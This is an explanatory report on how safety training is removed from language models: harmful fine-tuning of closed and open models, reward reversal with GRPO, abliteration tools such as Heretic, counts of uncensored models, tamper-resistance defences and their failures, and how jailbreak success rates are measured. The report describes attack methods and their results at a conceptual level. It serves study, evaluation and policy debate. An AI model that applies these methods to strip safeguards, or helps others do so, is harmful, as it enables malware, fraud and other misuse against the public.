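Removing safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo took ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, it took five updates to the weights. The test requests covered 11 categories of prohibited use, including malware and fraud, so ten examples can't have taught the models the answers. The models could already produce them, and the additional training made the models refuse less often.

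The lower half of the table shows that people can also remove safeguards by accident. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, used to make models more helpful. One pass of training on either collection made both models answer more harmful requests. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. Safeguards weakened more consistently in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against refusing. The account of models drifting back towards pretraining, which Ji and colleagues published a year later, predicts the same result.

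Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training much less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but the person doing it may not notice the damage. The researchers give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students, trusts the original developer's safety work and never checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Microsoft (2026) advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities.

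### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

These results meant that keeping a model's weights secret offered little protection if customers could pay to change them. OpenAI already screened customers' training data in 2023, but its screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm score, so better screening was possible. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues also wrote ten examples that no tool they tried flagged, including GPT-4, and training on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. Screening also can't prevent accidental damage, because the data that causes it contains nothing harmful.

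A company that runs the training can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. When the researchers added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. They reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing.

Two years later the services were still vulnerable. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tunable models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon offered for fine-tuning. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google did not. GPT-4o mini scored the altered models' answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. The most effective method scored close to the maximum on nearly every model, despite the screening. A training run cost about $50 on average.

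The results depended heavily on the method. Harmful examples alone gave GPT-4o a score of only about 0.35, so a company that tested its service with such examples would have underestimated the danger. Several newer models were also more vulnerable than older ones.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and has no safeguards. This is a good reason to test what a model could do without refusals before offering it for fine-tuning. But the comparison goes too far for closed models, because the company keeps control of the altered copy. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current services resist this kind of attack.

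### Rewarding the model for complying

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed refusals without supplying a single harmful answer. (Mark Russinovich also led the Microsoft study that introduced Crescendo.) They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a second model gives each one a score r_i. The algorithm then compares each score with the others in the group:

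A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score, σ is its standard deviation, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth answer more likely, and the process repeats with a new group of answers from the model.

In safety training, a refusal of a harmful request would score well. The Microsoft researchers reversed the scoring, giving the best scores to answers that fulfilled the request in detail. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions, which helps preserve its other abilities.

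The model writes its own training examples, so the attacker only has to supply requests, and one was enough. The request was for a fake news article that could cause panic, which is mild compared with most of what models refuse. The researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on it and tested the result on 44 categories of harmful requests. The attack success rate, here the share of requests that the test's judge counted as answered, rose from 13% to 93% and was at least 60% in every category, including terrorism and violent crime.

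The researchers applied the method to 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They ranked methods by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of its ability the model kept, so a method that badly damages the model can't score well. Training on one request scored 79% on average, and training on a larger set scored 81%. Abliterated copies of the same models scored 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers adjusted their own training to each family of models but used abliterated copies published by others.

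It is not clear how such a mild request undoes so many refusals. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after the training. The average fell from 7.97 to 5.96, with lower ratings for 93 of the requests. So the training changed the model's harm ratings as well as its refusals. But 5.96 is still on the harmful side of the scale, and a model that gives that rating could be expected to refuse many of the requests. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

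When researchers trained an image generator only on sexual prompts, the share of harmful images it produced for such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that a language model can already produce the content it refuses to provide, whereas an image model may have to learn some harmful content from scratch.

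Russinovich and colleagues did not publish their code but offer it to researchers on request. Microsoft says it is not arguing that safety training is ineffective, since the training reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

### Suppressing the refusal direction

Abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of a model's weights, doesn't need a reward or example answers. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on six small open-weight models. One of the attacks was a refined form of suppression, which acts while the model runs. They made 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if any attempt produced at least part of the requested content.

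Suppressing the direction raised the average success rate from 48% to 94%, but this understates the effect because two of the six models rarely refused to begin with. Mistral-7B, for example, answered 99% of the requests unmodified and 89% with the direction suppressed. For the four models that had refused a substantial share of the requests, the average rose from 23% to 94%.

Until late 2025, abliterating a model required some knowledge of its internals. A free program called Heretic now does it automatically in as little as a few minutes, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Financial Times journalists used Heretic to remove the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialised hardware. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told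 the Financial Times that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### How many altered models are there?

Published counts range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News (NPR) | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| WXXI News (NPR) | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
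| The Insider, citing the Financial Times and the security company Alice | 2026 | Models made with Heretic, by its developer's count | Over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |
| 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original models altered by any method | 3,471 |
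| 10a Labs | Same period | The originals plus copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |

NPR's two figures show a tenfold increase in abliterated models since 2024. They are the best evidence of growth because both count models on the same site. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in other ways.

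Stokel-Walker's figure, which he published in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026, covers three tags and is only slightly higher than NPR's from two months earlier. The small difference doesn't show that growth has stopped, because uploaders choose their own tags, a model can have several, and some altered models have none.

10a Labs, a security company, reports the highest total because it includes repackaged copies. An original model is often too large for a home computer, so other users compress it and upload the result. The company found 8,164 such copies, an average of 2.4 for each original, and three accounts made 52% of them. It also counted 547 merged models and 178 datasets. GPT-5 sorted all of these in a single pass that nobody checked by hand, so the totals are approximate.

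The Heretic developer's count of 3,500 models is plausible if it includes copies, but much less so if it means separate originals. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 338 original models a month in the four and a half months after Heretic's release, up from 89 a month before it. A little over half of the originals published after the release were made with Heretic, which implies about 800 by early March 2026. At the average rate of copying, these would have become about 2,700 models, and there would have been more by the time the developer gave his figure. He also claims more than 13 million downloads, but one person or automated system can download a model many times.

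Two academic studies used broader definitions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, inferred from models' descriptions and ancestry that 11,598 models on Hugging Face lacked safeguards. That count includes models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories. According to 10a Labs, he found that the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model may still refuse some requests even if its uploader claims it never will.

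Most of these counts cover only Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to five other platforms. None of the counts measures how often people use the models, because a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine.

Published software shows part of what people build with uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them. GPT-5 classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new programs per month began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, as uncensored models were becoming easier to install. Convenience seems to matter more to developers than the number of models available.

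### Altered models as a commercial service

Customers no longer have to download an altered model to use one. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including GPT and Claude models, and also offers several that it advertises as uncensored. One of them costs $0.20 per million input tokens. The company commissioned an altered Mistral model, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 77 programs on GitHub that use this model or Venice.ai's service, including at least one clone of WormGPT.

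Abliteration.ai offers an altered version of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, through a web page or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company openly advertises the service for offensive cyber operations and for testing AI agents. Customers can add their own moderation, and the company is working on ways to prevent violence, but it does not yet have robust identity checks. Several companies now host altered GLM and DeepSeek models, and AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sends each request to whichever of them is available.

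These services lower the barrier further because customers can rent access to a much larger model without owning the hardware to run it. Of the altered models that 10a Labs catalogued, 41% had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The company hosting a rented model can still ban a customer if its rules call for it.

### What does removal cost in capability?

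Models mostly keep their general abilities after safety training is removed, as Arditi and colleagues had already found for abliteration. The rows below show the Microsoft study's results for gpt-oss-20b. The first four are scores on tests of ability, the fifth is the average of those four tests and two others, and the last three are attack success rates on different sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Unmodified | Trained on one request | Abliterated |
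|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 49% | 55% | 55% |
| School mathematics | 79% | 82% | 78% |
| Following instructions | 69% | 59% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| Average of six ability tests | 58.5% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

For this model, neither alteration reduced the average score. The knowledge score rose, probably because of how the altered model handles the test, since neither method teaches a model any facts. But the model trained on one request became worse at following instructions, and the abliterated copy did worse on misconceptions. Across all 15 models, Russinovich and colleagues found that their method reduced ability less than the two older methods they tested, and usually left models within a few percent of the original.

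Closed models altered through a fine-tuning service show a similar pattern. Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a broad knowledge test before and after attacking them. Three scored roughly the same both times, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower afterward.

The bottom rows of the table suggest another drawback, which tests of general ability don't measure. The abliterated copy answered 98% of the requests in AdvBench but only 18% of those in StrongREJECT, whose judge also considers how specific and convincing an answer is. The requests differ too, so answer quality may not explain the whole gap. Removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge or skill it lacks, and the gap suggests that an altered model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer of little use.

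These ability tests consist mostly of short questions, and the Microsoft study covers models of up to 20 billion parameters. The results are weak evidence of whether an altered model could carry out a long task, such as breaking into a network over several hours.

### Why do defenders and researchers use these models?

Security work often requires material that models are trained to refuse to produce. For example, companies need phishing messages to test their defences and malware samples to build malware filters. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said that police could use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Abliteration.ai's co-founder similarly argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them.

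Defenders can need models with their safety training removed, as Hugging Face's investigators found when closed models blocked their work. But this is an argument for giving such models to people who can show what work they do, and a service without robust identity checks can't distinguish defenders from attackers. According to SC Media, some security companies value abliterated models for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

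Weidmann defends Heretic on political grounds, so identity checks would not satisfy him. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that very few companies decide what is acceptable for everyone else. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His objection to concentrated power has some merit, but it doesn't address what an individual could do with a capable model that never refuses. Hunter worries that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who wants to build a bomb, especially if that user has nobody else to talk to.

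## Can public weights be protected against such changes?

Developers can make safeguards in public weights harder to remove, but none of the methods researchers have compared side by side keeps a model refusing when the attacker can choose how to alter it. Keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data has held up better, because an attacker can't restore facts the model never learned, but this only helps with harms that depend on rare knowledge.

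### Why a released copy can't be recalled

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot shut down or correct copies that others have downloaded. If a hosting site deletes the original, people who already have it can keep using it and upload it elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first *International AI Safety Report* on the point that nobody can roll back all existing copies once weights are public.

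This also makes the safeguards harder to design. When someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed service, the company can retrain the model or add a filter. A safeguard in a released file has to withstand attacks that people invent years later, because the developer can't fix it after release.

### Making refusals hard to train away

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which rewards a model for behaving safely after someone has tried to retrain it. Ordinary safety fine-tuning only rewards safe behavior before any such tampering.

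TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the algorithm simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. It measures how unsafe the attacked version is, then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · (average over attacks of U(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · R(θ)

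U measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, R measures how much ordinary ability it has lost, and the two λs set the balance between them. Suppose two versions of a model both answer 30% of a set of weapons questions correctly, but after a simulated attack the first answers 65% and the second 35%. TAR's training favors the second version, whereas ordinary safety training does not distinguish between them.

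The choice of U made a large difference. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's training error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, which then recovered. Pushing the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty about the next token worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but not directly hazardous. Guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge, and the last column gives the score on a test of unrelated general knowledge.

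| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU's protection mostly disappeared under attack, while the TAR models' scores stayed close to guessing. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the biosecurity version lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. The scores after attacks are averages, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those used in its training.

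TAR did much less to protect refusals. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak attempts from a standard test succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. (The first figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

Another approach makes harmful fine-tuning backfire. Each step of fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that reduces the model's error fastest. SEAM, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model until the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else, leaving a compliant model of little use.

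### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals matters less if the model lacks the information to answer. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

The researchers filtered the pretraining data in two stages. First, a program searched for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to such threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the remaining documents to separate the worrying ones from ordinary biology. Because the classifier read so few documents, the filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

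For most of pretraining, the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, in a short final phase of training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

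The filtered models did no better than chance on the WMDP biology questions when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately. When shown all the options together, they did somewhat better than chance but still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. Filtering did much less damage to general abilities than TAR did, although standard tests might miss some effects of removing one document in twelve.

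The attack was also much longer than those used against TAR. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing post-pretraining methods. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breakers, the defence that diverts a model's activations, but did not restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

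Even so, 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how good an attacker's data would need to be, and according to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps grows with model size.

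A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both supplied the passage and retrained the model. They argue that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker for a long project in which the model would have to combine many documents.

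The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false biology written by another language model. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

The more serious limitation is that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model but does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from their training data and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent the uses that sellers of WormGPT advertise. A model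 that can write business emails can also write phishing emails, and removing everything useful for malware would also remove much of what a model needs to write ordinary software.

### What stronger tests found

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their defence against, but a real attacker can keep changing the attack until it works. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several proposed defences as case studies and warned against relying on them in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and a later one found that the TAR defence struggled to resist fine-tuning and left models less fluent and less capable. O'Brien's team did not use TAR as a comparison for that reason, and because it requires so much computation.

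*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presented at a data-mining conference in August 2026, is the broadest test so far. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with everything but is too damaged to help anyone. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

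Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, reaching a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, more than the other defences did. But the TAR model's knowledge score was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the original model. Eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This loss is far greater than the one Tamirisa and colleagues measured, though they used an easier test.

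Hossain and colleagues then tested seven published defences, each on three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two of the defences reduced Llama's knowledge score to below 10%, yet it still gave harmful answers after an attack.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When the researchers tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B's score after a short attack with very little harmful data fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. So these methods may help a company avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident when adapting it, even if they don't stop someone from removing them on purpose.

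Most of the models in the study had no more than 8 billion parameters, but size doesn't seem to protect a model. In preliminary tests, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model 0.93. The study tested only defences that make models refuse, not data filtering, so its finding that every model could be altered doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the fine-tuning defenses TAR and SEAM with simple attacks that involve no training, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A judge model decided whether each answer was harmful, and a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variations of an attack succeeded. Counting this way raises the success rate, but ten variations chosen in advance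 still achieved 85% of the full rate on average.

TAR held up better than SEAM in these tests, but it is hard to tell by how much because the paper gives the success rate against TAR on one set of requests as 33% in one table and 77% in another, apparently for the same attack. The results for SEAM are clearer, with attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B rising from no more than 2% to at least 73% on all three sets of requests.

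These results make sense if fine-tuning attacks mostly remove refusals and teach the model little. TAR and SEAM try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, but much of the knowledge is already in the weights. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models and likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of safety. Kuo and colleagues propose adding their own attack to the training, which lowered the attack's success rate by 10–20%.

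### Attacking a model before releasing it

If a model's refusals won't last after release, its developer can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to do this by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

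They imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

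The altered gpt-oss was compared with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already in circulation.

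The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model hadn't refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an attack over many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. They are good evidence about attackers who would use similar methods with fewer resources. But the test gives a lower bound on the worst case, since someone else might find better data or better software for running the model. Wallace and colleagues list several such possibilities, including further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out. The estimate also dates from 2025, and copies of the model will still exist when attackers have better tools.

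In the comparison with other open-weight models, the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated how dangerous its competitors could become and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. The more worrying problem with comparing each release with the last one is that, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a series of models could each add a little risk and together cross a dangerous threshold. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

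The test also provided limited evidence about filtering: halving the data seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed every document their blocklist flagged, which may be why their models lost the knowledge.

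Few other developers seem to have run such tests. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a month before OpenAI's paper, that public disclosures showed no sign that leading open-weight developers had rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally published no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models. Testing only the released version of a model mostly measures how often it refuses.

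### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder.

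Both sides have commercial interests here. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones. The evidence supports half of the companies' claim about vulnerabilities. Open weights have clearly helped researchers find weaknesses, because without them nobody outside a closed developer could have located the refusal direction or measured how shallow safety training is. Fixing the weaknesses is harder, because a developer can improve its next model, but anyone who wants the vulnerable version can keep it.

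The argument about defenders is stronger, because closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. But the most capable models are still closed, and security researchers cited in the NPR story carried by WXXI News say that companies using them to find and patch vulnerabilities may have an advantage over attackers with open models. That advantage lasts only while open models lag behind and the developers of closed models let defenders use them for this work.

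In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models organised by NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy it was to get such software. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer whose model is easy to turn to dangerous uses could be liable for the results under existing American tort law, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

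A ban on releasing new models would leave existing copies in use. A ban in the United States alone would also not cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which says its open-weight Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks. But the most dangerous open-weight models may not have been released yet, and their developers can still withhold them.

### What can a hosting site do?

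The *International AI Safety Report* notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. A rule based on purpose is hard to apply to abliterated models, because the same file can help a criminal, a security tester or a novelist. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", so the site does not block the whole category. A rule against any model that fails to refuse would be easier to enforce, but it would also exclude ordinary base models, which many researchers need.

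Removing a model from the main site would still make it harder to find, and most people who want an uncensored model probably won't search far for one. It would do little to stop determined users, who can get copies elsewhere or make their own from the original weights. Weidmann, who developed Heretic, is working to keep his program available in case sites like Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

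## How often do jailbreaks succeed, and which models resist best?

Published success rates for jailbreaks range from below 1% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. In most of the recent independent tests, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models resisted better than xAI's Grok or Mistral's models. The size of the gap depends on how many tries the attacker gets, what the attacker asks for and who judges the answers.

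### Counting requests or attempts

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, write out the main versions of the attack success rate (ASR) as formulas. Let I(d, n) be 1 if the judge counts attempt n at request d as a success, and 0 if not. With D requests and N attempts at each, the two most common versions are

ASR_avg = Σ_d Σ_n I(d, n) / (D · N)

ASR_@N = Σ_d max_n I(d, n) / D

The average attack success rate (ASR_avg) is the share of attempts that succeed, while ASR_@10 is the share of requests for which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a tester sends 100 requests ten times each, and 40 of them get a harmful answer once while the other 60 never do, the same answers give an ASR_avg of 4% and an ASR_@10 of 40%. Some studies also count a request as answered if any of several different attacks works on it.

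Luo and Han of the National University of Singapore also measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models, with up to 80 tries at each. Vicuna, an open-weight model, answered 58% of the requests at least once within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose only from 5% within 5 tries to 9% within 80.

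Published comparisons often ignore how many answers each method gets per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for its new method and 31% for GCG, the gradient search. GCG's rate was based on one answer per request, while the new method's was based on the best of 392. Even if each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them will include a harmful one about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better.

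Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested how often Llama 2 7B Chat would comply with repeated plain requests, without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words more randomly than usual, and got at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the five-point difference means little. Researchers should show that a new jailbreak succeeds more often than repeated plain requests before claiming that it works.

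Xu and colleagues point out that an attack can have a high success rate in one study and still fail to reproduce consistently.

Jailbreak success depends on the number of messages as well as the number of tries. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that people who spread a jailbreak over a conversation succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of requests, while automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates. Some of that difference may come from using human attackers, but automated attacks show a similar gap. According to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, the circuit breakers that failed against more than half of the automated Crescendo conversations had limited a range of single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%.

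### Requests that aren't harmful

A success rate also depends on what the testers ask for. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused came from a large study in which each request was meant to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Models answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. These rates are less alarming than they look, because the requests include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

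The same study reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed.

### What HarmBench and StrongREJECT corrected

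By 2023 researchers were mostly choosing their own requests and judges, so nobody could compare their results. HarmBench, published in 2024, tried to fix this with a common test of 510 harmful behaviours, and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It also supplied a trained model to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Many earlier studies had used a list of refusal phrases and counted every answer that contained none of them as a success.

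StrongREJECT, from the same year, gives a low score to a model that agrees to help but produces vague or useless text, rather than treating every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. This may partly explain why the abliterated copy of gpt-oss-20b did so much worse on it than on the older AdvBench.

Neither benchmark made success rates fully comparable across studies. HarmBench uses only single messages, and Luo and Han argue that standard benchmarks still lack a common rule for counting tries. Two studies can therefore use HarmBench's requests and judge and still report rates that should not be compared.

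### When the judge is wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate the success rate when successes are rare. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 truly succeed. The judge catches 9 of the 10 successes but also wrongly flags 3% of the 990 failures, which adds about 30. It classifies about 97% of the attempts correctly, yet the researcher reports about 39 successes, or 3.9%, when the true rate is 1%.

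Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

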